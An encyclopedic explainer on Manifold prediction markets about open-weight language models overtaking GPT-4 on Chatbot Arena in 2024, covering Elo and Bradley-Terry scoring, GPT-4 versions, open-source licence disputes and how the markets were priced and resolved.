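# Manifold markets on an open-weight model outranking GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in 2024

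## How Manifold markets and Chatbot Arena scores work

Manifold is a website where people trade on the answers to questions. During 2023 and 2024, its users bet on whether a language model with freely downloadable weights would score higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena by the end of 2024. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates chatbots by people's votes.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 was the obvious model to compare against because, as Ars Technica reported, a version of it led Chatbot Arena from about 10 May 2023, a week after the leaderboard opened, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in late March 2024.

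### Trading on a question

Anyone with an account can post a question on Manifold, with a closing date and a description of how they plan to decide the answer. Other users then buy YES or NO shares with mana (Ṁ), a play currency that they can't exchange for cash, though Manifold's earlier rules let them donate it to charity at Ṁ100 to the dollar. When the market ends, each correct share pays Ṁ1 and each wrong one pays nothing. A YES share therefore costs between Ṁ0 and Ṁ1, and a price of Ṁ0.75 means that traders as a group are treating the event as 75% likely. A trader who thinks the chance is 85% expects to make Ṁ0.10 on each share at that price, and buying shares pushes the price up towards Ṁ0.85.

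Manifold users can trade without another person on the other side. According to Manifold's FAQ, the site fills orders first from users who have offered to trade at a fixed price, then from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The program trades from a pool of mana that the market's creator and others put in, and when the pool is small, one big bet can move the price a long way. News also moves the price. A Manifold employee recounted in *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* that the price on the site's release-date market jumped after an executive at Microsoft Germany mentioned at an event on 9 March 2023 that GPT-4 was about to come out.

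On Manifold, the creator of a question also decides its answer, which is called resolving the market. Creators may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional circumstances. Markets usually resolve to YES or NO, though a creator can also choose a percentage in between.

A market can also resolve to N/A, which cancels it. Everyone who traded gets their mana back, and anyone who had already sold shares at a profit loses that profit, even if this takes their balance below zero. A trader who bought YES at 20% and turned out to be right would get back only their stake. Manifold now reserves this outcome for moderators and staff. Under the older rules, creators could cancel their own markets, and Manifold listed controversial resolution criteria as a valid reason, so a question with an unclear term was a likely candidate for cancellation.

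A market's price can stay below 100% even after the event has plainly happened. Suppose an open-weight model passes GPT-4 in the spring, but the creator will not resolve the market until 31 December. A trader who buys YES at 94% pays Ṁ94 to receive Ṁ100 in the winter, a gain of about 6% for tying up mana for about eight months when there may be better uses for it. Manifold offers loans against open bets for this reason (under the older rules, 2% of the amount bet each day). The model could also lose its lead before the check, or the creator could read the question differently. The main market on this bet, Manifold's *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating*, at one point stood at 94% above a comment, apparently from its creator, that read "technically I can only resolve on December 31th". The missing 6% therefore did not reflect only doubt about the leaderboard.

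### From votes to a score

LMSYS, a research organisation of students and faculty at Berkeley, UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, ran Chatbot Arena in 2023 and early 2024. The team later formed a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation for several turns before voting for the better answer or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal which models answered. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena*, their paper on the method, that they filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, or roughly 8,000 votes per model.

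To turn votes into scores, LMSYS borrowed from chess. In the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the team adopted the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. If model A has score $R_A$ and model B has score $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% expected chance of winning a head-to-head vote. With a 100-point lead, the higher-scored model's chance is about 64%, an example worked through in *GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on a similar voting site for other generative models. With a 400-point lead, its chance is 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

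The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no predictions, so anyone who uses the scale has to fix its level by convention. *ArtifactArena* (2026), for instance, which applies the same scale to a different kind of contest, sets the average at exactly 1000. A score of 1185 therefore means nothing on its own. Comparing one model's March score with another's August score is risky, so a fair comparison takes both scores from the same table.

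The formula says what a given pair of scores predicts. It does not say how to find the scores, and here LMSYS changed its method in December 2023. Until then it had used the online form of Elo, which updates ratings one battle at a time:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $E_A$ is the result the formula predicted for A, $S_A$ is the actual result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), and $K$ sets how far one battle can move the rating. With $K = 32$, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, much better than a language model whose weights are fixed. The same votes in a different order give different ratings, and LMSYS found the results so variable that it began shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and using the resulting spread of scores.

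LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It keeps Elo's win-probability formula but assumes that each model has one fixed strength. It calculates all the scores together by finding those that make the recorded votes most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the result. LMSYS gave two reasons for the switch in its December post, the *Chatbot Arena* update on new models and the Elo system. It had the complete record of battles, so it didn't need to update scores piecemeal, and most of the models did not change over time. The average scores and rankings stayed almost the same, but the margins of error, which had been too wide, became narrower. LMSYS kept the word "Elo" on the leaderboard, and traders on Manifold kept using it, although they were technically betting on Bradley-Terry scores.

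The new method assumes that a model's strength is fixed, so two different models cannot share an entry. LMSYS had until then pooled all votes for "GPT-4", although OpenAI had replaced one version with another on 27 June 2023. LMSYS therefore split the entry into GPT-4-0314, the version of 14 March 2023, and GPT-4-0613, the version of 13 June. The split matters for the bet because the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older.

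LMSYS called this surprising and was unsure how to explain it. Users may really have preferred the March version, but visitors and their prompts might also have changed over the summer. The March version had also been retired in June, so it had never been compared with the models that arrived later. LMSYS put it back online to check, and its earlier results still held after 1,000 new votes.

### Score and rank

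Every score comes with a confidence interval, a range in which the true value plausibly lies. The more votes a model has, the narrower the range. The leaderboard of early 2024 had a rank column which took these intervals into account, so that a model's rank was one plus the number of models that were clearly better than it. In the notation of Chiang and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$\text{rank}(m) = 1 + \#\{m' : \text{lower end of } m' > \text{upper end of } m\}$$

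Models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank. A late March 2024 table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists Claude 3 Opus (1253), GPT-4-1106-preview (1251) and GPT-4-0125-preview (1248) as tied for first. GPT-4-0613 (1158) and Mistral Large (1157) are tied for eighth.

The rule favors new models, because a model with few votes has a wide confidence interval and fewer rivals are clearly above it. It can therefore share a rank with a model that outscores it by a fair margin. A model can also score higher than GPT-4 without ranking higher, so a one-point lead is enough for a bet on "Elo rating" but may not be enough for a bet on rank.

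Some question writers dealt with this explicitly. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), a question on another forecasting site, used the rank column, with the score as tie-breaker. Arena has since changed that column. In its November 2025 post *Ranking method*, the company switched to a "raw rank", which follows the order of the scores, and moved the uncertainty into a separate "rank spread".

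### Which GPT-4?

By late March 2024 the leaderboard had four entries called GPT-4, and a fifth followed in April. The scores and vote counts below are from the Tom's Guide table. The last column applies the formula to the gap between each version and the highest-scoring one.

| GPT-4 version | Released | What it was | Score, late March 2024 | Votes | Predicted win rate of GPT-4-1106-preview against it |
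|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | March 2023 | The original | 1185 | 33,499 | 59% |
| GPT-4-0613 | June 2023 | Update with better function calling (use of outside software) | 1158 | 51,860 | 63% |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | November 2023 | First GPT-4 Turbo | 1251 | 54,141 | – |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, revised to reduce "laziness" | 1248 | 34,825 | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | April 2024 | Later GPT-4 Turbo | not yet out | – | – |

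For example, GPT-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) leads GPT-4-0613 by 1251 − 1158 = 93 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.2325, and 1/(1 + 10^−0.2325) is about 0.63, so the formula predicts that visitors will prefer the best GPT-4 to the worst one 63% of the time. Chiang and colleagues report a 68% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo in 2,564 direct battles between the two up to January 2024. The two figures can differ because the fitted scores use battles against every opponent and count a tie as half a win.

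A 93-point gap, equivalent to a 63% win rate, is a modest edge in any single conversation but a large one on the leaderboard. The best model in the table with downloadable weights was Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1148. It was 10 points behind GPT-4-0613, 37 behind the original GPT-4 and 103 behind GPT-4-1106-preview. Someone betting on "GPT-4" without naming a version could have meant any of these three. Newer versions didn't always score higher, since the June 2023 version scored below the one it replaced.

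The fitted scores also changed while the models stayed frozen, because more votes had come in and new opponents had joined. Between the December post and the March table, the original GPT-4's lead over the June version shrank from 49 points to 27, while GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the June version grew from 64 to 93.

The fifth version of GPT-4 took back first place from Claude 3 Opus in April, as The Decoder reported in *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). In May OpenAI released GPT-4o, which made the term "GPT-4" ambiguous. GPT-4o belongs to the GPT-4 family by name, but it was a new model, and someone who wrote "GPT-4" in 2023 could hardly have meant it. Whether it counts makes a large difference, because a version of GPT-4o led the whole leaderboard on 5 December 2024 with a score of 1366, according to Good Judgment Open. If GPT-4o counts, and an open-weight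 model has to beat the best GPT-4, then on that date it had to beat the top-ranked chatbot on the site.

Traders asked "Which GPT-4?" in comments under both the main market and Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4*, a related market that used a different test. Comments under the latter also asked, "Does this include 4o?" Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT4* avoided most of this ambiguity by naming GPT-4(-1106) as the bar.

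### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the public can download, whatever the licence. "Open source" is an established, narrower term for software under a licence that meets the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains. OSI points out in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that such a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour.

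Meta's Llama models are the standard example of the gap between open weights and open source. When it released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, Meta (2024) called it "our state-of-the-art open source large language model". Anyone who accepted the terms could download the weights. But the licence requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. It also bars everyone from using Llama 3's output to improve a rival language model. The first restriction affects very few companies, but a licence that treats one group of users differently does not meet the definition of open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI says the whole Llama 3 series is not open source "by any stretch of the imagination".

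The gap between open models and GPT-4 in the bet depended on whether models with restrictive licences counted as open. On the leaderboard in the LMSYS post of December 2023, the five highest-scoring open-weight models all had licence restrictions. The best of them, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, scored 1105, which was 48 points behind GPT-4-0613. The best model under a true open-source licence was OpenChat-3.5, which scored 1077 and was 76 points behind. Most people on Manifold seem to have counted restricted models as open. The description of Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* is unusual in saying so explicitly. It requires code and weights to be openly available, "regardless of the license".

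## When open-weight models passed each GPT-4 version in 2024

Open-weight models passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in two steps. In April 2024 they overtook the two versions that came before GPT-4 Turbo, first with Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere and then, by a wider margin, with Meta's Llama 3 70B. The three GPT-4 Turbo versions stayed ahead until the end of July, when a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, outscored all of them. (The 70B and 405B in these names are the number of weights, in billions.)

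### Command R+ and the older versions

In late March, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat was already just 10 points below GPT-4-0613 in the Tom's Guide table. With a gap that small, the formula predicts that visitors will prefer the lower-scored model 49% of the time.

On 9 April, LMSYS listed Command R+ in 6th place. Cohere had published its weights under a non-commercial licence, so the model was open-weight but not strictly open source. LMSYS's announcement, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Who Needs OpenAI's GPT-4?*, described Command R+ as "matching" GPT-4-0314 after more than 13,000 votes. Others made stronger claims. The blogger Willison wrote in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that it was "beating one of the GPT-4s", and Ruder (2024), a researcher at Cohere, wrote in *Command R+* that it outperformed "some versions of GPT-4".

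It had certainly passed GPT-4-0613. In late March, GPT-4-0613 was 27 points below GPT-4-0314, so a model level with GPT-4-0314 would have been roughly 27 points above GPT-4-0613, with a predicted win rate of 54% against it.

Command R+ had also passed GPT-4-0314 by about the end of July, if a three-point lead counts. "Matching" suggests that the two were tied in April. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) includes a table from about the end of July in which Command R+ has 1189 points (confidence interval 1187–1191) and GPT-4-0314 has 1186 (1183–1188). The intervals overlap slightly, so the votes did not clearly separate the two models.

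Command R+ passed a version of GPT-4 nine days before Meta released Llama 3, so Llama 3 was not the first open-weight model to do so. The best version of GPT-4 was still far ahead. OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 on the same day that Command R+ reached 6th place, and two days later the new model led the leaderboard with more than 8,000 votes.

### Llama 3 70B

The day after its release on 18 April, Llama 3 70B was tied for 5th, according to Virtualization Review's *Meta's Llama 3 Cracks Top 5 of AI Leaderboard, Only Non-Proprietary Model*. That placing was provisional because voting had only just begun. LMSYS published the full result on 22 April, when the 70B model had more than 12,000 votes and was still in the top five. LunarCrush, a social media analytics site, includes the announcement in its collection of LMSYS posts.

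The four models clearly above Llama 3 70B were almost certainly Claude 3 Opus and the three GPT-4 Turbo versions, the strongest on the leaderboard at that point. Llama 3 70B therefore ranked above both older GPT-4 versions and below every Turbo version. The end-of-July table in *Gemma 2* shows the same order. Llama 3 70B, at 1206, is 20 points above GPT-4-0314, and their confidence intervals are well apart. It is 39 points below GPT-4-0125-preview, 44 below GPT-4-1106-preview and 50 below GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09.

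GPT-4o arrived in May and raised the leaderboard's top score again. Mantic's *What will the highest elo of an open-source model on chatbot arena* (2024), a copy of a Manifold question, gives the scores on 24 May as 1287 for GPT-4o and 1203 for Llama 3 70B, the best open-weight model. With an 84-point gap, Llama 3 would be expected to win 38% of its battles against GPT-4o.

Llama 3 did much better in English. Chatbot Arena has separate leaderboards for some languages and types of prompt, and the 70B model had risen to the top of the English leaderboard by early May, according to LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024). The post also gives the model's results in direct battles with the three GPT-4 Turbo versions. The win rates exclude ties, and the last column is a rough 95% range calculated from the number of votes.

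| Opponent | Votes without ties | Llama 3 70B's win rate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 349 | 50.7% | 45–56% |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 881 | 48.6% | 45–52% |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | 1,437 | 47.7% | 45–50% |

All three results are consistent with an even contest, and none shows that Llama 3 is better. *Arena Learning* (2024), a paper on training models with simulated Arena battles, reports a similar result in an English-only table from June. Llama 3 70B scored 1227 and GPT-4-1106-preview scored 1232, with overlapping intervals. So Llama 3 70B was roughly level with one GPT-4 Turbo version in English, but still about 44 points behind it across all languages.

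Command R+ showed the reverse pattern. It was 64 points behind Llama 3 70B in the English table but only 17 behind in the overall table of late July. Cohere had designed the model for many languages, and its place beside GPT-4-0314 evidently depended a good deal on votes on non-English conversations.

### Llama 3.1 405B and the Turbo versions

Several open-weight models matched or slightly passed GPT-4-0314 in early summer. According to the LMSYS posts on LunarCrush, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was "matching" GPT-4-0314 on 7 June, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B had "just edged past" Llama 3 70B by 17 June. Google's Gemma 2 27B followed at the end of the month. But none came close to GPT-4 Turbo. In the late July table, the best of this group, DeepSeek-V2, has 1220 points, 25 fewer than the lowest-scoring Turbo version.

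Llama 3.1 closed that gap at once. LMSYS published its results on 30 July, after about a week of testing and more than 10,000 votes for the series. These are the most relevant rows of the table in *Gemma 2*. The table must date from within a day or two of the announcement, because it includes Gemma 2 2B, which Google released on 31 July, but not the Gemini model that joined the leaderboard on 1 August.

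| Model | Open weights | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | No | 1286 | 1283–1288 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 1279 | 1275–1284 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 1271 | 1267–1274 |
| Gemini Advanced | No | 1266 | 1263–1268 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | Yes | 1262 | 1255–1270 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | No | 1256 | 1253–1258 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | No | 1250 | 1247–1253 |
| **Athene-70B** | Yes | 1245 | 1239–1253 |
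| GPT-4-0125-preview | No | 1245 | 1243–1247 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | Yes | 1244 | 1235–1252 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | Yes | 1206 | 1204–1208 |
| **Command R+** | Yes | 1189 | 1187–1191 |
| **Qwen2-72B** | Yes | 1187 | 1184–1190 |
| GPT-4-0314 | No | 1186 | 1183–1188 |

Llama 3.1 405B clearly beat two of the three Turbo versions, since the bottom of its interval (1255) is above the tops of theirs (1253 and 1247). It led the third, GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09, by only 6 points, which predicts a 51% win rate, and their intervals overlap. The May version of GPT-4o still led Llama by 24 points.

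LMSYS announced the model as #3, while a Hugging Face post, *Llama-3.1 models finally get their Chatbot Arena ranking*, puts it 5th. Both are right. Four models had higher scores, but the leaderboard's rank counts only those that are clearly better once confidence intervals are taken into account. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly better, which made Llama 3rd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't count because its interval, which starts at 1267, overlaps Llama's, which reaches 1270.

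The Hugging Face post also reports that the 70B model's score rose from 1206 for Llama 3 to 1244 for Llama 3.1, which put it in 9th place. This time the place seems to be the official rank, since eight models are clearly above it in the July table, though it is 13th by score. The new score was within a point of GPT-4-0125-preview's. Athene-70B had the same rounded score as that GPT-4 version, so Llama 3.1 405B was the only open-weight model to lead any GPT-4 Turbo version in rounded score.

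### August to December

The next open-weight model to take the lead was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, Nvidia's retrained version of Llama 3.1 70B. It entered the leaderboard on 24 October at #9, but was only #26 with "style control", an optional Chatbot Arena setting that adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers. A trader commenting on the question copied by Mantic said it was the highest-rated open model on 19 November, with 1269 points.

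Three other candidates appeared in the autumn and winter. Nexusflow's Athene-V2 entered voting on 15 November. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both have 1257 points in an early 2025 table in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), 12 fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a much bigger step. It entered voting on 26 December, and on 30 December the leaderboard's operators, by then called LMArena, announced that it ranked #7. They called it the best open model and the only one in the top ten, so Nemotron-70B had dropped out since October. The early 2025 table gives DeepSeek-V3 1318 points, 49 more than Llama 3.1 405B, which predicts a 57% win rate for DeepSeek-V3 between the two.

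The markets differed on when someone would check the leaderboard, so the exact dates matter. The update log of LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* has an update dated 18 December, two undated ones a few days later and another dated 30 December. A check on 20 December would have used the 18 December update, from before DeepSeek-V3 had received any public votes, while a check on 31 December would have found the model in 7th place.

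The best open-weight score on 18 December is less certain. The nearest firm figure is Nemotron-70B's 1269 a month earlier, which Athene-V2 or Llama 3.3 could have passed by 18 December. Arena has since released its full leaderboard history as a public dataset, where readers can look up the exact score for either date. The uncertainty is unlikely to matter for a bet on an open-weight model outranking GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, because Llama 3.1 405B had already outscored both in July.

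DeepSeek-V3 could matter for a bet that counted GPT-4o. It may well have passed the original GPT-4o from May by the end of the year, but it almost certainly did not pass the newest version, which scored 1366 in early December. No earlier open-weight model seems to have come close to that version.

### The overtakings by version

The margins below come from the late July table, except the one for GPT-4-0613, which that table doesn't include. GPT-4-0314 has two rows because Command R+'s lead over it was too small to confirm from the votes.

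| GPT-4 version | First open-weight model above it | Date | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | Command R+ | 9 April 2024 | About 27, estimated from its tie with GPT-4-0314 |
| GPT-4-0314, by score | Command R+ | Tied on 9 April, ahead by late July | 3 (intervals overlap) |
| GPT-4-0314, clearly | Llama 3 70B | 22 April 2024 | 20 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 July 2024 | 17 |
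| GPT-4-1106-preview | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 July 2024 | 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 July 2024 | 6 (intervals overlap) |

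## What the markets asked, how they were priced and how they resolved

### Shabashev's market on Arena scores

The market tied most closely to Chatbot Arena was *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating*, which Fedor Shabashev created. Shabashev planned to compare the highest score of any open-source model with GPT-4's score. The terms exclude rank, as well as two other measures that LMSYS printed beside the scores: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers.

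The terms refer to "GPT-4's Elo rating" without specifying which version of GPT-4. A commenter asked "Which GPT-4?" and got the reply "Any of them". A copy of the page from 20 September 2024 omits commenters' names, so it's not certain that Shabashev wrote the reply. The reply is tagged "predicts YES", which means its writer held YES shares and stood to gain from the reading that was easiest to satisfy. Shabashev could still have written it, because Manifold lets creators bet on their own markets.

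If outranking any version of GPT-4 was enough, Command R+ met the condition on 9 April 2024. The table applies this reading and some stricter ones to the record. The scores to beat come from the late July leaderboard, with two exceptions. The score for the newest GPT-4o is the one Good Judgment Open gives for 5 December, and the score for GPT-4-0613 is an estimate.

| What "GPT-4" means | Score to beat | First open-weight model clearly or narrowly above it | Result on 20 December | Result on 31 December |
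|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any version | About 1159 | Command R+, 9 April | YES | YES |
| The original, GPT-4-0314 | 1186 | Llama 3 70B, 22 April | YES | YES |
| The best GPT-4 Turbo | 1256 | Llama 3.1 405B, 30 July | YES, narrowly | YES |
| GPT-4o as released in May | 1286 | Possibly DeepSeek-V3, late December | Probably NO | Uncertain |
| The newest GPT-4o | 1366 | None | NO | NO |

The table has two result columns because the terms include two dates. They refer to GPT-4's score "as of December 31, 2024", but also to the latest leaderboard update by 20 December. DeepSeek-V3 arrived between the two dates, so the choice of date changes the result, but only if the model to beat is the May version of GPT-4o.

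Shabashev did not define "open source", and none of the three comments in the September copy mentions licences. On a strict definition, neither Command R+ nor any Llama model qualifies, so none of the overtakings in the table up to July would count. The market could then have resolved YES only if a model with a less restrictive licence beat GPT-4. This reading seems unlikely because most people on Manifold used the term loosely, but the terms don't exclude it.

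The market's opening date and final resolution are unconfirmed, as are its prices before and after downloadable models overtook versions of GPT-4 in April. If such models count and only had to outrank the original GPT-4 or any one version of it, the terms imply YES on both December dates.

### Why the price was 94%

On 20 September 2024, Shabashev's market had 40 traders, Ṁ8,503 in trades and a price of 94%. Llama 3 70B had passed the original GPT-4 five months earlier, and Llama 3.1 405B had passed the best GPT-4 Turbo in July.

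Noise in the leaderboard can't explain much of the missing 6%. By 17 September the leaderboard had almost 1.9 million votes on 145 models, according to LMSYS's *Chat with Open Large Language Models* (2024). Llama 3.1 405B had led the original GPT-4 by 76 points in July, and neither score had a margin of error above 8 points, so more votes were not going to reverse the lead.

The cost of tying up mana until December explains more of the gap between 94% and 100%. Buying YES at 94% would have returned 6.4% in 102 days, which compounds to about 25% a year, but a trader who regularly finds badly priced questions on Manifold might earn more on those. Such a trader could have left the price at 94% even if completely sure of YES.

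Some of the gap could also reflect doubt about how Shabashev would interpret the terms. If traders wanted a 3% return for waiting, a price of 94% would imply that they put the probability at about 97% (0.94 × 1.03), leaving a 3% chance of an unfavourable interpretation. The price alone doesn't show how much of the gap came from each effect.

A forecast from the same week suggests that few traders expected the strictest reading. On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without staking money, 28 forecasters gave a Llama model an 18% chance of leading Chatbot Arena at the end of September, and the question resolved No (Metaculus, *Will a Llama model be ranked #1 overall*, 2024). Traders in Shabashev's market would hardly have priced it at 94% if they had thought that an open model must beat the newest GPT-4o, which was near the top of the leaderboard.

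### The market that resolved N/A

Manifold user MarlonK created a market called *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* It drew 73 traders and about Ṁ24,000 in trades, but nobody won. MarlonK named GPT-4-1106 as the model to beat but left the other terms unfinished. An open model had to be better on "at least X standardized major benchmarks", and MarlonK promised to specify the number later but never did. AI researchers also had to agree that the model was better, and it had to be "verifiably open source, with its codebase freely available to the public".

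On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.1 405B passed this threshold in July by 12 points. Most of the argument in the comments was about what "codebase" meant for a language model, which has weights, code for running them, code for training them and training data. The terms didn't specify which of these the public needed access to.

Traders questioned early on what would count as "open source". One asked whether releasing only the weights for download would be enough, as the French company Mistral had done with some of its models. Another recommended against counting such releases, arguing that nobody can run a model from the weights alone. A third asked whether "open source" meant the strict definition or just "available".

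After Llama 3.1 came out, traders disagreed about whether it met the codebase requirement. One thought the requirement plainly ruled Llama out, and had already put a large share of their mana on NO. Another pointed out that Meta had published its training code and that the code for running the model had always been open. This trader wrote that if the training data had to be public too, the answer would always be NO, because copyright stops companies from publishing it. The trader wondered whether the market was "just a bet on how this question will get answered".

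The trader with the big NO position had asked MarlonK, the market's creator, for a ruling and concluded that MarlonK was inactive, which left the decision to Manifold's moderators. Comments in a September 2024 copy of Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* show how this affected the price. A moderator, writing in a personal capacity, saw a strong case for NO, bought Ṁ250 of it and was confused that the price was so high, apparently around 60%. The trader answered that they were hedging in case the moderators read the terms differently, and offered to spend Ṁ2,000 on NO at any price down to 35%.

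That offer didn't hold the price down for long. A list of related questions on Manifold showed the market at 76% on 10 January 2025, after the deadline, so by then either other traders had filled the offer or its owner had withdrawn it.

The Manifold market was still unresolved on 22 February 2025 and resolved N/A on 9 May, so even traders who had read the codebase requirement carefully earned nothing from it. No explanation appears with the decision, but a moderator who chose YES or NO would have had to invent the number of benchmarks and decide what counted as a codebase.

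This market also helps explain Shabashev's 94%. Llama 3.1 405B was probably the leading candidate in both markets, and it had beaten GPT-4-1106-preview on the same leaderboard. The price was tens of points lower when traders seriously doubted whether a model would qualify.

### A YES for the same model

A user called tk faced the same dispute over Llama and settled it. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*, a small market with 22 traders, required an open-source model from Meta to have a higher average score than GPT-4 on three tests: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage) and ARC (school science questions).

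Meta had not reported a HellaSwag score for Llama 3.1 405B. According to tk, this was probably because of contamination, which means that test questions had got into the training data. The other two scores were higher than GPT-4's:

| Test | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| ARC | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | Not reported |

GPT-4's three scores add up to 278.0 and Llama's two add up to 185.5, so Llama needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag to have the higher average. It could have scored slightly lower than GPT-4 on that test and still met the condition. The scores were not quite comparable, because GPT-4 was given a few worked examples before each test and Llama was not.

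On 3 January 2025, tk resolved the market YES, citing the two test results and Llama's higher score on Chatbot Arena. Someone objected that the 405B model was "not open source, just open weights". The reply was that it depends on who you ask, and tk had already decided to count it. The Arena score wasn't in the original terms, but it helped make up for the missing test.

### Betting on the score itself

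Tetraspace's market was on the highest score of any open-source model on Chatbot Arena at the end of 2024, so it didn't depend on which version of GPT-4 was used for comparison. Its range was 1200 to 1700, and any result outside that range would resolve at the nearer end. On 16 December 2024, the copy on Mantic had 28 traders and an expected score of 1286.

In a numerical market of this type, traders still buy YES and NO shares, but a YES share pays a fraction of Ṁ1. If the scale is linear, the payout is

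$$\frac{\text{final score} - 1200}{500}$$

An expected score of 1,286 corresponds to a price of about Ṁ0.17, and each extra leaderboard point adds Ṁ0.002 to the payout.

The market still had no definition of open source, and traders asked for one. One pointed out that the licence of Athene-V2, a contender that autumn, allowed only personal use, and that Llama's was more permissive but still not strictly open source. Another posted a long analysis of the Llama 3.3 licence by OpenAI's o1-preview, which also concluded that Llama was not strictly open source. On about 14 December, Tetraspace ruled that a model would count if a random member of the public could legally download the weights and publish the outputs. Under this rule, Llama counts despite its 700-million-user clause, and so does a model with a non-commercial licence.

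The traders' estimate was 17 points above the best open-model score that a commenter had reported in November, but it was probably still too low. DeepSeek-V3 entered voting ten days after the copy and had 1318 points in an early 2025 table. If the market resolved near that figure, a YES share bought for Ṁ0.17 paid about Ṁ0.24. The resolution is unconfirmed, and the score on 31 December may have differed slightly.

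Another Manifold market, *EOY 2025* (2024), depended on the gap between open and closed models rather than on a single opponent. It required the best closed model to lead the best open-weight model by less than 50 points on the Arena's coding leaderboard at the end of 2025. The gap was 58 points on 27 July 2024, three days before LMSYS published Llama 3.1 405B's results. Even so, the market's eight traders put the chance at only 29% in January 2025. The creator also specified that the market would resolve at 50% if LMSYS stopped evaluating models.

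Chatbot Arena markets about closed models had the same problem with the name "GPT-4". Accrue's *Markets by VictorsOtherVector*, a page on a site that tracks prediction markets, lists one on whether Google's Gemini Ultra would outscore "an OpenAI's GPT-4 model" before May 2024. It had 48 traders and a last price of 90%. Another market by the same creator, with 15 traders and a last price of 97%, required a model to beat GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's own models could count.

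### Markets on benchmarks

Other creators used fixed tests instead of people's votes. A user named Elon chose AlpacaEval, which scores a chatbot by how often a language model prefers its answers to a reference model's. The market would resolve YES if an open-source model came within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate by 1 January 2025, "using any evaluator". A trader who bought Ṁ500 of YES argued that Nvidia's Nemotron already met the condition if "GPT-4" meant the original version. The price was 83% in January 2025 and the same on 17 May, but the outcome is unconfirmed.

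The MMLU market, *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, was created by a user called oldmacdonald and had a simpler threshold, GPT-4's score of 86.4%. A trader commented that a model had technically reached it already through contamination, referring to an LMSYS experiment in which researchers matched GPT-4 with a much smaller model by training it on reworded test questions.

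This market also had the broadest definition of open source. Any model counted if people outside the organisation could get the weights, even if the licence allowed only research use or hackers had leaked them. The creator included leaks because they were worried about misuse and the spread of powerful models, which a leak also makes possible. Tetraspace's criterion would exclude a leaked model because it requires the download to be legal. Llama 3.1 405B's score of 88.6% implies YES if the creator accepted Meta's way of running the test, but the resolution is unconfirmed.

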